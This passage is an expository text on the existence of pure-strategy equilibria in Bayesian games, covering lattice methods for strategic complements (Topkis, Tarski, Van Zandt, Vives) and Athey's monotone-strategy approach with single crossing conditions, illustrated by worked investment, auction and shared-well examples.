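Kakutani's theorem and Glicksberg's extension of it require each player's best replies to form a convex set. Randomising makes the set convex. So does a payoff that is concave in the player's own action, because the average of two best actions is then at least as good as either. Proofs for games of strategic complements need neither randomisation nor concavity. In these games, higher actions by others make a player want a higher action too. The investment game is an example, since the bonus makes investing more attractive when the opponent is more likely to invest. Best replies therefore rise with the other players' strategies, and a fixed-point theorem for increasing functions gives an equilibrium in pure strategies.

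### Lattices and supermodular payoffs

A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements x and y have a least upper bound, the join x ∨ y, and a greatest lower bound, the meet x ∧ y. The join of two numbers is the larger one and the meet is the smaller. Pairs of numbers form a lattice if we compare them component by component, so that the join of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (1, 1). A player who splits a budget of 1 between two uses does not have a lattice of actions, because he can afford (1, 0) and (0, 1) but nothing at least as large as both. A lattice is complete if every nonempty subset has a join and a meet in the lattice. The interval [0,1] is complete, but the open interval (0,1) is not, because no number in it is at least as large as all the others.

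Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, develop a theory of games on lattices that Donald Topkis introduced in 1979. It has two main conditions on player 1's payoff u₁(a₁, a₂):

- The payoff is supermodular in his own action, which means that u₁(x ∨ y, a₂) + u₁(x ∧ y, a₂) ≥ u₁(x, a₂) + u₁(y, a₂) for all actions x and y.
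- The payoff has increasing differences in the two players' actions. If a′ is higher than a, the gain u₁(a′, a₂) − u₁(a, a₂) never falls as a₂ rises.

Supermodularity restricts the payoff only when an action has several components. If actions are single numbers, x ∨ y and x ∧ y are x and y in some order, so the two sides of the supermodularity inequality are equal.

Neither condition requires derivatives, but derivatives show how they differ from concavity. Suppose actions are single numbers and payoffs are twice differentiable. Concavity in a₁ restricts only ∂²u₁/∂a₁², which must be at most zero, while increasing differences restrict only ∂²u₁/∂a₁∂a₂, which must be at least zero. We can therefore drop all assumptions about the shape of a player's payoff in his own action if we restrict how the players affect each other.

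| | Concavity | Lattice structure |
|---|---|---|
| Set of actions | Convex and compact | A complete lattice |
| Own action | Payoff is concave | Payoff is supermodular |
| Effect of others' actions | Continuous | Increasing differences |
| Set of best replies | Convex | Has a greatest and a least element, which rise with others' strategies |
| Fixed-point theorem | Kakutani | Tarski |

### Why best replies rise

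**Theorem (Topkis).** Suppose f(x, y) is supermodular in x and has increasing differences in x and y. Let y ≥ y′, let x maximise f(·, y) and let x′ maximise f(·, y′). Then x ∨ x′ also maximises f(·, y), and x ∧ x′ also maximises f(·, y′).

The proof is a chain of inequalities:

Lattice structure can make best replies monotone, which allows an existence proof that doesn't need the convex best-reply sets that concavity provides. Let f(x, y) be a player's payoff from action x when the other players' actions are y, and suppose that f is supermodular in x and has increasing differences in (x, y). If x is optimal against y, and x′ is optimal against some y′ ≤ y, then 0 ≤ f(x′, y′) − f(x ∧ x′, y′) ≤ f(x ∨ x′, y′) − f(x, y′) ≤ f(x ∨ x′, y) − f(x, y) ≤ 0. The first and last inequalities follow from optimality, the second from supermodularity and the third from increasing differences. Every difference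 in the chain is therefore zero, so x ∨ x′ is optimal against y and x ∧ x′ is optimal against y′. This means that the set of best replies increases with y in the strong set order. If the action profiles form a complete lattice and each player always has a greatest best reply, Tarski's fixed point theorem then gives a pure-strategy equilibrium.

The first inequality holds because x′ is best at y′, and the second is supermodularity rearranged. The third follows from increasing differences, since x ∨ x′ ≥ x and y ≥ y′. The last holds because x is best at y. The chain begins and ends with 0, so every term equals 0, and both claims follow.

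When y = y′, the theorem shows that the join and meet of two best actions are also best. So if the action set is compact and the payoff is continuous, the set of best actions has a greatest and a least element. Both are nondecreasing in y. For the greatest, if y′ ≤ y, the join of the greatest best actions at y′ and y is best at y, so the greatest best action at y is at least as large as the one at y′.

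For example, suppose that two neighbouring workshops each install 0, 1, 2 or 3 machines. Each machine earns 1, plus 1 for every machine next door, because a busier street attracts more customers. One machine costs 3, two cost 4 and three cost 8. A workshop with *a* machines earns *a*(1 + *b*) before costs when its neighbour has *b*, so the payoff has increasing differences. But the first machine adds 3 to the cost, the second adds 1 and the third adds 4, so the payoff is not concave, and the set of choices {0, 1, 2, 3} is not convex.

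| Machines next door | Payoff from 0 | Payoff from 1 | Payoff from 2 | Payoff from 3 | Best replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 and 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 and 3 |

If the neighbouring workshop installs one machine, installing none and installing two are both best replies, but installing one, the average of the two, loses money. Kakutani's theorem therefore does not apply without randomisation. However, as the neighbour's choice increases from zero to three machines, the greatest best replies (0, 2, 2, 3) and the least best replies (0, 0, 2, 2) never fall. The game has three equilibria without randomisation, in which both workshops have no machines, both have two, or both have three.

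### Tarski's fixed-point theorem

Topkis's theorem gives a rising map, and Alfred Tarski's theorem of 1955 gives such a map a fixed point.

**Theorem (Tarski).** If X is a complete lattice and f is a nondecreasing function from X to itself, then f has a fixed point. The greatest fixed point is the join of all x with f(x) ≥ x.

To prove it, let D be the set of points with f(x) ≥ x, which contains at least the lowest point of X, and let z be the join of D. For every x in D, z ≥ x, so f(z) ≥ f(x) ≥ x. Thus f(z) is an upper bound of D, and since z is the least upper bound, f(z) ≥ z. Applying f to both sides gives f(f(z)) ≥ f(z), so f(z) is in D and cannot exceed z. Hence f(z) = z. Every fixed point belongs to D, so z is the highest fixed point.

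The theorem requires neither continuity nor any notion of distance. For example, if f is a nondecreasing function from [0,1] to itself, its graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. Since f can jump only upwards, it cannot jump from above the diagonal to below it, so its graph must meet the diagonal at a fixed point.

Let f return each player's greatest best reply to the others' strategies. Any equilibrium x satisfies f(x) ≥ x, because each player's equilibrium strategy is at most his greatest best reply. The greatest fixed point of f is therefore the greatest equilibrium. Using least best replies instead gives the least equilibrium.

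### Complementarity survives averaging over types

In a Bayesian game, the objects to order are strategies. Suppose the game would be supermodular for every type profile if types were publicly known, and player 2 changes from s₂ to a strategy s₂′ that is at least as high for every type. Then for each type t₂, player 1's gain from choosing a′ rather than a lower action a does not fall. His interim gain is an average of these gains over t₂, so it does not fall either. His interim payoff is also supermodular in his own action, because averaging preserves the inequalities that define supermodularity. The Bayesian game is therefore supermodular too (Vives and Vravosinos 2024, *Strategic complementarity in games*).

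Concavity also survives averaging, but it does not supply a notion of closeness in which strategies are compact and payoffs continuous. Suppose player 2 chooses a number between 0 and 1 and follows the digit strategies, with 1 in place of investing and 0 in place of staying out. Among pure strategies, their weak limit is to always choose 1/2. If player 1's payoff contains the square of player 2's number, the average of that square is 1/2 for every n but 1/4 in the limit. The order-based proofs do not need weak limits, because a sequence of strategies that only rises, or only falls, converges at each type.

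Weaker forms of complementarity can be lost when a player averages over his opponent's types. Without private information, it is enough to assume single crossing in the opponent's action, meaning that a player who prefers a higher action still prefers it when his opponent's action rises. Suppose player 2 has two equally likely types. Against one type, player 1's gain from the higher action is −1 if player 2 chooses low and −3 if player 2 chooses high. Against the other type, it is 2 in both cases. Single crossing holds against each type, but the average gain falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so player 1 switches to the lower action when player 2 moves up. This cannot happen under increasing differences, because the gain against the first type could not fall from −1 to −3.

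Milgrom and Roberts can also treat some games that become supermodular when they replace every payoff by its logarithm, which does not change the best action against known actions. With private information, the replacement can change a player's choice, because he maximises his expected payoff, not the expected logarithm of his payoff. Amir and Lazzati (2016), in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, face a similar problem when players can acquire better information before they act. They avoid a standard ranking of signals that uses only the order of payoffs, because expected payoffs involve sums.

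### Is the set of strategies a complete lattice?

The natural order on strategies is pointwise, with s ≥ s′ if s(t) ≥ s′(t) for every type t. The join of finitely or countably many measurable strategies is then their pointwise supremum, which is measurable. But Tarski's theorem needs a join for every set of strategies, including uncountable sets, whose pointwise supremum may not be measurable.

Van Zandt (2010), in *Interim Bayesian Nash equilibrium on universal type spaces for supermodular games*, uses this pointwise order, and Van Zandt (2017), in lecture slides with the same title, gives an example of a set of measurable strategies that has no join. Let G be a non-measurable set of types, and for each g in G consider the strategy of investing only if one's type is exactly g. Each of these strategies is measurable, but their pointwise maximum, investing whenever one's type is in G, is not.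 Any measurable upper bound must therefore prescribe investing on a set strictly larger than G. Removing one type outside G from that set gives a smaller measurable upper bound, so there is no least upper bound.

#### Ignoring sets of types with probability zero

Xavier Vives avoided this problem in 1990 by treating two strategies as the same if they agree for almost every type. In the example, the strategies and their join then all count as the strategy of never investing.

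In general, a join now exists because countably many strategies are enough to determine it. Given any set of strategies with values in [0,1], we can choose a countable subset whose pointwise supremum has the largest possible average over types. We get this subset by combining countable subsets whose averages approach the least upper bound. If another strategy in the set exceeded this supremum on types with positive probability, adding it would raise the average, which is already the largest possible. The supremum is therefore an upper bound for almost every type, and no upper bound can be lower.

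Milgrom and Roberts state the corresponding result for functions whose values have one or more components. With atomless types, a player's strategies then form a complete lattice, and Tarski's theorem gives a greatest and a least pure-strategy equilibrium, in both of which almost every type plays a best reply.

#### Iterating from the top

Van Zandt wants every type to play a best reply. He lets each type have its own beliefs, without assuming a common prior, so there may be no distribution that determines which sets of types we can ignore. He solves this problem by using only countable operations.

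**Theorem (Van Zandt).** Suppose that action sets are compact metric lattices, and that payoffs are bounded, measurable in types and continuous in actions. Suppose that each player's payoff is supermodular in his own action and has increasing differences in his own and the others' actions, and that his beliefs vary measurably with his type. Then the game has a greatest and a least pure-strategy equilibrium, and in both every type plays a best reply.

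The proof for the greatest equilibrium starts from s⁰, the strategies in which every type chooses the highest action. Let s¹ be the players' greatest best replies to s⁰, let s² be their greatest best replies to s¹, and so on.

1. No strategy is higher than s⁰, so s¹ ≤ s⁰. Greatest best replies rise with the others' strategies, so s² ≤ s¹, and the sequence continues to fall.
2. At each type, the falling sequence of actions converges. Call the limit s. It is measurable because it is the limit of countably many measurable functions.
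3. For every type t of player 1 and every action a, the action that sⁿ⁺¹ assigns to t is at least as good as a against sⁿ. Payoffs are bounded and continuous in actions, so expected payoffs converge, and s(t) is at least as good as a against s. The limit is therefore an equilibrium.
4. Any other equilibrium e satisfies e ≤ s⁰. If e ≤ sⁿ, then e is at most the greatest best reply to e, which is at most the greatest best reply to sⁿ, namely sⁿ⁺¹. So e is below every sⁿ and hence below s.

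The hardest part is to show that a greatest best reply is measurable, since each type may have uncountably many best actions. Van Zandt uses a theorem by Castaing and Valadier, which provides countably many measurable strategies whose actions at each type come arbitrarily close to every best action of that type. The joins of the first two strategies, the first three, and so on form a rising sequence of measurable strategies that converges to the greatest best reply. Vives's approach needs fewer such steps, but Van Zandt's interim approach relies on continuity in actions, and he asks whether a weaker assumption would suffice.

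This theorem places no condition on how types are related. Players may observe the same number, and their beliefs may link states into infinite networks like those in Simon's and Hellman's games. The iteration does not require choosing among equilibria separately on each network, which no measurable rule could do in those games. Those games therefore lack an equilibrium because of their payoffs as well as their type spaces. If both players in Hellman's game always wanted to copy each other, an equilibrium would exist on the same type space.

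### When are the greatest and least equilibria monotone?

Van Zandt's theorem assumes no order on types, so its equilibrium strategies need not be monotone in type. The earlier *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Vives and Van Zandt, 2007) adds conditions under which they increase with type. *Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Vives, 2007) summarises the result.

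**Theorem (Van Zandt and Vives).** Suppose that, in addition to the conditions above, types have an order and

- each player's payoff has increasing differences in his own action and the types of all players;
- a higher type of a player has higher beliefs about the others' types, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance.

Then the greatest and the least equilibrium are both in monotone strategies.

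With two players, the condition on beliefs means that, for every level c, a higher type of player 1 assigns at least as high a probability to t₂ exceeding c as a lower type does. Affiliated types satisfy it, and so do independent types, because a player's beliefs then do not vary with their own type. In the earlier example of correlated types with joint density 1 + (2t₁ − 1)(2t₂ − 1), type t₁ believes that t₂ exceeds c with probability 1 − c + (2t₁ − 1)(c − c²), which rises with t₁ for every c between 0 and 1.

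The proof uses the same iteration. Suppose player 2's strategy is monotone. Player 1 then gains more from choosing a higher action when t₂ is higher, both because player 2 takes a higher action and because t₂ may affect the payoff directly. The gain is also larger when t₁ is higher, and a higher t₁ raises the average gain further by shifting player 1's beliefs towards high values of t₂. By Topkis's theorem, his greatest best reply rises with his type. The iteration begins with the highest strategies, which are constant and so monotone. Each round preserves monotonicity, and so does the limit.

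Reny considers this existence result perhaps the strongest possible for Bayesian games with strategic complements. It requires neither atomless types nor a joint density. In the coordination game where both players see the same number t, let R be the higher action. A player who sees t is certain that the other has also seen t, so higher types have higher beliefs. In the least equilibrium both players always choose L, and in the greatest both always choose R. The alternating strategies lie between these two and are not monotone, which the theorem allows. The greatest equilibrium need not be the better one, since here each player earns 2 in it and 10 in the least.

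Types need not be numbers. Van Zandt's slides describe a game in which people decide whether to adopt a technology that is more useful if their neighbours in a network adopt it too. Nobody knows the whole network, and a person's type is the set of his own neighbours. One type is higher than another if it contains all the same neighbours and some more. If links form independently, someone with more neighbours also expects other people to have more, so the condition on beliefs holds. In the greatest and the least equilibrium, gaining neighbours can then turn a person into an adopter but never the reverse. Athey's theorem does not cover this game because the types are discrete, correlated and have no natural ranking along a line.

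### Finding the extreme equilibria of the investment game

Investing is action 1 and staying out is action 0, so player 1's payoff is a₁(t₁ − k + ba₂). If b is positive, the gain from investing rises with the opponent's action and the player's own type. Since types are also independent, all the conditions hold.

With k = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the best reply to the cutoff x is the cutoff β(x) = 0.2 + 0.4x. A lower cutoff is a higher strategy because more types invest, so the highest strategy, where every type invests, has cutoff 0, and the lowest has cutoff 1.

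| Round | Cutoff, starting from everyone investing | Cutoff, starting from nobody investing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.312 | 0.376 |
| 4 | 0.3248 | 0.3504 |

Each round multiplies the distance between the cutoff and 1/3 by 0.4, and after ten rounds both sequences are within 0.0001 of 1/3. The greatest and least equilibria coincide, so 1/3 is the only equilibrium cutoff.

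The two sequences also show which choices a player can rule out. In the first round, as at the start of the report's example, a player invests if his type is above 0.6 and stays out if it is below 0.2, whatever his opponent does. A player who knows this about his opponent then invests if his type is above 0.44 and stays out if it is below 0.28. Milgrom and Roberts prove that in any supermodular game, the strategies that survive this repeated elimination all lie between the least and the greatest equilibrium. *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games* (Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to games with a continuum of players and no order on types.

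The theorem of Van Zandt and Vives also covers grids of types. Take the ten types 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. If everyone invests at first and players repeatedly switch to their greatest best reply, the process stops at "invest from 0.3 up". If nobody invests at first and players repeatedly switch to their least best reply, it stops at "invest from 0.4 up". These are the two equilibria without randomisation found earlier, and the third equilibrium lies between them.

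#### Equilibria that the iteration misses

Now let k = 1.2 and b = 1.5. The best reply to the cutoff x is 1.5x − 0.3, or the nearer of 0 and 1 if that value falls outside [0, 1]. As in the earlier game with k = 1.1 and b = 1.2, everyone investing (cutoff 0) and nobody investing (cutoff 1) are both equilibria, and there is a third between them. Here its cutoff is 0.6, since 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.6.

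Iteration from the top starts at the cutoff 0 and stays there, and iteration from the bottom stays at 1. Neither reaches the cutoff 0.6. Starting close to 0.6 does not help, because each round multiplies the distance from it by 1.5. A start at 0.59 leads to 0.585, then 0.5775, and eventually 0, while a start at 0.61 leads to 1. The theorem also gives no useful bound on behaviour here, because the least and greatest equilibria are the lowest and highest strategies in the game.

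The extreme equilibria do allow predictions. A player's payoff never falls when the other player invests more, and Milgrom and Roberts show that in such games every player likes the greatest equilibrium best and the least one worst. In this example, the average payoff is 0.8 at cutoff 0, 0.08 at cutoff 0.6 and 0 at cutoff 1.

They also prove that a change that makes higher actions more attractive cannot lower either extreme equilibrium. When b = 0.4, cutting the cost k from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the cutoff from 1/3 to 1/6. If the opponent's behaviour stayed fixed, the cutoff would fall by only 0.1. The rest of the fall comes from each player responding to the other's greater willingness to invest. The middle equilibrium can move in the opposite direction. When b = 1.5, cutting k from 1.2 to 1.1 raises the middle cutoff from 0.6 to 0.8, so fewer types invest even though investing is cheaper. Vives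 and Vravosinos report a theorem by Federico Echenique that equilibria that respond in this way are unstable.

### Games without complements

#### Reversing one player's order

Many games have strategic substitutes, meaning that a player wants a lower action when others choose higher ones. With two players, we can often make such a game supermodular by reversing the order of one player's actions. If we reverse player 2's order, so that smaller actions count as higher, then each player wants a higher action when the other's action is higher.

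For example, suppose that investing is free but the venture suffers from crowding, so that a player of type t earns t if he invests alone and t − 1.2 if the other player invests too. The best reply to a cutoff x is the cutoff 1.2(1 − x), or 1 if this exceeds 1. If both players start by always investing and then repeatedly switch to their best replies, both stay out in the next round, both invest in the round after that, and so on forever. If we reverse the order on player 2's strategies, the highest profile has player 1 always investing and player 2 never investing. This is an equilibrium, since player 2 would earn at most 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 by investing. The lowest profile, with the roles exchanged, is also an equilibrium. A third equilibrium, in which both players use the cutoff 6/11, lies between them.

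Milgrom and Roberts apply the reversal to two firms that choose quantities, provided that a larger quantity from one firm lowers the other's marginal revenue. The firms' costs can be any continuous functions of quantity. Milgrom and Roberts also apply it to Hendricks and Kovenock's model of oil exploration with private information, where each firm would rather wait and learn from the other's well. In that model, the equilibrium in which firm 1 drills early most often and firm 2 least often is best for firm 2 and worst for firm 1.

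The reversal also helps with Stinchcombe's question about firms that choose quantities and observe the same input prices. If there are two firms and their payoffs meet the conditions on continuity and substitutes, Van Zandt's theorem gives an equilibrium in pure strategies, even though the firms' types have no joint density. An equilibrium in monotone strategies is harder to obtain. Once we reverse firm 2's quantities, we must also reverse its types so that higher types choose higher actions. The condition on beliefs then requires that a firm not expect higher costs for its rival when its own costs are higher, which holds if costs are independent but fails if they are positively correlated.

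With three firms the reversal fails because at least two must have the same order, and their quantities are still substitutes.

#### How far can one choose the order?

Vives and Vravosinos point out that the scope of the method depends on whether the order is part of the game or chosen by the researcher. If we could choose an order after finding the equilibria, most games would count as games of strategic complements, but this would not help us find the equilibria. Even that freedom is not enough in Hellman's game. To make every type want to copy the other player, we would have to swap the labels U and D for a set of types that follows the same parity rule as the equilibrium strategies, and no measurable set follows that rule.

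#### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays his own bid. Suppose bids are multiples of 0.01 and a bidder values the object at 1. His opponent bids 0 when her value is low, which happens half the time, and bids a higher amount h when her value is high.

| Opponent's high bid h | Payoff from bidding 0.01 | Payoff from bidding h + 0.01 | Best bid |
|---|---|---|---|
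| 0.30 | 0.495 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.40 | 0.495 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 0.60 | 0.495 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

When the opponent's high type raises her bid from 0.30 to 0.40, the bidder raises his own. When she raises it to 0.60, he stops competing with the high type and bids just enough to beat the low type. His best reply therefore rises and then falls as the opponent's strategy increases, which cannot happen with strategic complements. Reversing the order does not help, because the best reply would still change direction.

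Against any fixed strategy of the opponent, a bidder with a higher value has at least as much reason to bid high, because he gains more from winning. His best reply therefore rises with his own type, although it does not rise with the opponent's strategy. Athey and Reny need only the first, weaker property to prove that an equilibrium exists.

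## How do monotone strategies give existence without complementarity?

Athey's existence proof requires each player's best reply to rise with the player's own type, as in the auction example, but not with the other players' strategies, so actions may be complements, substitutes or neither. The proof considers only monotone strategies. When there are finitely many actions, a short list of numbers describes each such strategy, and Kakutani's theorem applies without randomisation or concave payoffs.

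### Single crossing against monotone opponents

Player 1's interim payoff V₁(a, t; s₂) has single crossing in his own action and type if the following holds for any actions a′ > a and any types t′ > t:

- if V₁(a′, t; s₂) ≥ V₁(a, t; s₂), then V₁(a′, t′; s₂) ≥ V₁(a, t′; s₂);
- if the first inequality is strict, so is the second.

Athey's condition requires each player's interim payoff to have this property whenever the other players use monotone strategies. It does not restrict the payoff when they use other strategies, or how a player's best reply changes with the others' strategies. The gain from the higher action may also shrink as the type rises, for example from 5 to 1, as long as it does not become negative.

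Under this condition, each player has a monotone best reply to monotone strategies, in which each type chooses his greatest best action. To see that it is monotone, suppose type t chose a and a higher type t′ chose a lower action a′. Type t weakly prefers a to a′, so t′ does too. Then a is also a best action for t′, which contradicts a′ being his greatest. Other best replies need not be monotone, because indifferent types can choose any of their best actions.

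### Describing a strategy by its jump points

Suppose a player has M + 1 actions A₀ < A₁ < … < A_M and types in [0,1]. A monotone strategy is then a step function, described by the types x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x_M at which the action rises. With x₀ = 0 and x_{M+1} = 1, types between x_m and x_{m+1} choose A_m. For example, if the actions are 0, 1 and 2, the jump points (0.3, 0.7) mean that types below 0.3 choose 0, types between 0.3 and 0.7 choose 1, and the rest choose 2. The jump points (0.5, 0.5) describe a strategy that skips action 1.

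The list does not determine the action of a type exactly at a jump point, but that action does not affect anyone's expected payoff when types are atomless.

The set of all such lists is compact, and it is convex because an average of two ordered lists is also ordered. These averages do not involve randomising, unlike those in Milgrom and Weber's proof. In the investment game, the average of the cutoffs 1/3 and 1/2 is the cutoff 5/12, and every type has a definite action.

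### Why an average of best replies is a best reply

Kakutani's theorem also needs each player's set of best replies to be convex, and this requires single crossing a second time. Suppose the jump points (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6) both describe best replies to the same opponent strategy. Their average is (0.4, 0.5), in which types between 0.4 and 0.5 choose action 1. Type 0.45 chooses 2 under the first strategy and 0 under the second, so both are best actions for him. For the average to be a best reply, 1 must be a best action for him too. Type 0.3 chooses 1 under the first strategy and 0 under the second, so he is indifferent between them. By single crossing, type 0.45 then likes 1 at least as much as 0, so 1 is also a best action for him.

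The general argument is similar. Let w and y be the jump points of two best replies, let z be an average of them, and take a type t strictly between z_m and z_{m+1}, who chooses A_m under z. If he also chooses A_m under w or y, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, he chooses a lower action under one and a higher action under the other, because if both actions were lower than A_m, or both higher, his action under z would be too. Some other type r must choose A_m under w or y, since otherwise z_m and z_{m+1} would be equal.

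1. If r is below t, compare A_m with the lower action that is best for t. Type r weakly prefers A_m, so t does too, and A_m is a best action for t.
2. If r is above t, compare A_m with the higher action that is best for t. If t strictly preferred the higher action, r would as well, but A_m is a best action for r. So t is indifferent, and A_m is a best action for him.

The first case uses the weak half of the definition of single crossing, and the second uses the strict half.

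### Completing the proof

With two players, player 1's interim payoff against an opponent with jump points x is

V₁(a, t₁; x) = Σ_m ∫ u₁(a, A_m, t₁, t₂) f(t₂ | t₁) dt₂,

where the mth integral runs from x_m to x_{m+1} and f is the conditional density of the opponent's type. Moving a jump point slightly changes the range of integration slightly, so the payoff is continuous in x. It follows that the best-reply map has a closed graph, and Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point.

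**Theorem (Athey).** Suppose types lie in intervals and have a bounded joint density, each player has finitely many actions, and expected payoffs against monotone strategies are finite. If each player's interim payoff has single crossing in his own action and type whenever the others use monotone strategies, the game has an equilibrium in monotone pure strategies.

The proof turns a search over functions into a search over finitely many numbers. If two firms each choose among 100 prices, each firm's strategy has 99 jump points, so an equilibrium is a list of 198 numbers. Types may be correlated, and payoffs may depend directly on the other players' types. Milgrom and Weber's purification theorem is more restrictive on both points.

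Without a density, a small move of a jump point could greatly change the opponent's behaviour. Athey makes one exception, allowing a positive probability on the lowest types if they belong to a range of types that always chooses the lowest action, because no jump point then passes through them.

### The investment game with crowding

Let k = 0.2 and b = −0.5 in the investment game, so that a player of type t earns t − 0.2 if he invests alone and t − 0.7 if both invest. His gain from investing rises with his own type, whatever the opponent does, so single crossing holds. If the opponent's cutoff is x, the best-reply cutoff is

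β(x) = 0.2 + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.7 − 0.5x.

The best-response cutoff β(x) = 0.7 − 0.5x falls as x rises, because a player is more willing to invest when his opponent invests less. Tarski's theorem needs an increasing map, so it does not apply directly. But a single cutoff describes each strategy, and β is a continuous function from [0,1] to itself, so it has a fixed point. Solving x = 0.7 − 0.5x gives x = 7/15, or about 0.467. The opponent then invests with probability 8/15, which lowers a player's expected payoff from investing by 4/15, so type t expects t − 0.2 − 4/15 = t − 7/15 from investing.

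With two players, reversing one player's order also works. If player 1 starts by always investing and player 2 by never investing, repeated best replies give them cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.7, then 0.35 and 0.6, then 0.4 and 0.525, and both cutoffs approach 7/15. With three players, reversing the order fails, but the argument using jump points still works. If each other investor reduces a player's payoff from investing by 0.25, two rivals with cutoff x reduce it by 0.5(1 − x) on average, and the common cutoff is again 7/15.

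The interaction can even change sign, as in the markets Mason and Valentinyi mention, where a few entrants help one another but further entry causes crowding. Reordering the actions cannot turn such a game into one of strategic complements, but when types are independent, best replies in their model are still cutoff strategies.

### Refining the actions instead of the types

Athey extends the result to an interval of actions by solving the game on finer and finer grids. Single crossing is a condition on pairs of actions, so it still holds when other actions are removed. Each grid game therefore has a monotone equilibrium. By Helly's theorem, a subsequence of these equilibria converges for almost every type to a monotone strategy for each player. If payoffs are continuous in actions, the limit is an equilibrium, because any action in the interval is the limit of grid actions that were no better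 than the equilibrium action on the same grid.

For example, two farmers draw water from a shared well. A farmer of type t who draws an amount a when his neighbour draws a₂ earns ta − a²/2 − a·a₂/2, and types are independent and uniform on [0,1]. If the neighbour draws m on average, the best amount is t − m/2, or 0 if that is negative. In equilibrium m is about 0.3431. If the farmers can draw only multiples of 0.1, each draws the multiple nearest to t − m/2. In equilibrium m is now 12/35, about 0.3429, and the amount drawn jumps at types of about 0.221, 0.321 and so on up to 0.921. Type 0.5 draws 0.3 instead of about 0.328. The payoffs are concave, which makes the example easy to check with calculus, but the method does not use concavity.

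Replacing a continuum of types with a grid can eliminate symmetric pure equilibria. In the crowding game, suppose the types are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, each equally likely. If the opponent invests from 0.5 up, the best-reply threshold is 0.575, so type 0.5 should stay out. If the opponent invests only from 0.75 up, the threshold is 0.45, so type 0.5 should invest. A symmetric equilibrium therefore requires type 0.5 to randomise, investing with probability 0.4. The problem arises because, as the opponent's cutoff rises, the best-reply cutoff jumps from above it to below it, which cannot happen with strategic complements. A grid of actions leaves the distribution of types unchanged, so every game in the sequence has atomless types and a pure equilibrium.

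The limit argument also suggests an algorithm, since solving each grid game only requires finding the jump points. As with grids of types, the algorithm may miss some equilibria.

### Which games satisfy the condition?

Athey's condition is about interim payoffs, which depend on the other players' strategies, so we need to know which payoffs and type distributions imply it. The simplest case is independent types, where if a player's payoff has increasing differences in his own action and type, averaging over the others' types preserves this, whatever strategies they use. The crowding game is an example.

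If types are correlated, a player's type also affects what he expects the others to do. Athey shows that single crossing holds when types are affiliated and each payoff is supermodular in all players' actions and types. The reasoning is the same as in Van Zandt and Vives's theorem on monotone equilibria.

Let the types have the joint density 1 + (2t₁ − 1)(2t₂ − 1), as in an earlier example, so that a higher type expects the opponent to invest more often. With substitutes, this expectation lowers the gain from investing, and single crossing holds only if the effect is small enough. If the opponent's cutoff is x, the gain from investing changes with a player's type at the rate 1 + 2bx(1 − x). With b = −0.5, this rate is at least 0.75, so single crossing holds, and with k = 0.2 the equilibrium cutoff is about 0.460. With k = −1 and b = −3, a player facing an opponent with cutoff 1/2 expects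 0.25 − 0.5t from investing, so only types below 1/2 want to invest and single crossing fails.

Single crossing also holds when types are affiliated and payoffs are positive and log-supermodular, meaning that their logarithms are supermodular. Products and integrals of log-supermodular functions are log-supermodular. Affiliation means that the joint density of types is log-supermodular, so its product with the payoff is too. If the others' strategies are monotone, substituting them into this product and integrating over the others' types gives an interim payoff that is log-supermodular in the player's own action and type. The ratio V₁(a′, t)/V₁(a, t) therefore never falls as t rises, and once it reaches 1 it stays at or above 1.

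As the type rises, the difference between the payoffs from two actions can fall even as their ratio rises. Suppose a low type earns 12 from a high price and 10 from a low price, while a high type earns 6.5 and 5. The difference falls from 2 to 1.5 but the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.3, and both types prefer the high price.

Quah and Strulovici (2012), in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, apply this to firms that sell competing products and set prices after each observes a signal about demand for its own product. A firm's profit is its margin times its demand. Suppose that a higher signal or a higher rival's price makes demand less sensitive, in percentage terms, to the firm's own price, and that demand's response to rivals' prices meets corresponding conditions. Demand is then log-supermodular, and if signals are affiliated, a risk-neutral firm's best price rises with its signal when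 its rivals' prices rise with theirs.

### How averaging can destroy single crossing

Averaging over the opponent's types can destroy single crossing in a player's own type, just as it can destroy single crossing in the opponent's action. Quah and Strulovici give the example of the functions sin(t) + 2 and −2. The first is always positive and the second always negative, so neither crosses from positive to negative, but their sum, sin(t), does so repeatedly.

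Risk aversion can produce the same effect in a game. Suppose a player's type is his wealth w, and he gains 3 by investing if the other player stays out and loses 2 if both invest. Every type wants to invest if he knows the other will stay out, and to stay out if he knows the other will invest. Let his utility be w − w²/40, and let the other player invest with probability 0.55, independently of w. If his wealth is 4, investing changes his expected utility by 0.45 × 2.175 − 0.55 × 1.7, about 0.04, so he invests. If his wealth is 10, the change is 0.45 × 1.275 − 0.55 × 1.1, about −0.03, so he stays out. This utility function makes richer players more averse to the risk, so higher types invest less.

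Quah and Strulovici give the exact condition under which averaging preserves single crossing. Let f(t) and g(t) be the gains from a higher action in two situations, and suppose that both have single crossing. The functions satisfy *signed-ratio monotonicity* if, whenever f is positive and g is negative at some type t,

−g(t)/f(t) ≥ −g(t′)/f(t′) for every t′ > t,

and likewise with f and g exchanged. That is, the loss in the bad situation must not grow relative to the gain in the good one as the type rises.

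**Proposition (Quah and Strulovici).** The function αf + βg has single crossing for all nonnegative weights α and β if and only if f and g satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose f(t) > 0 > g(t) and let α = −g(t)/f(t). Then αf + g is zero at t, so single crossing requires αf(t′) + g(t′) ≥ 0 for any higher type t′, which is the inequality above. Conversely, if the condition holds and αf(t) + g(t) ≥ 0, then α ≥ −g(t)/f(t) ≥ −g(t′)/f(t′), so αf(t′) + g(t′) ≥ 0. The same steps work for strict inequalities.

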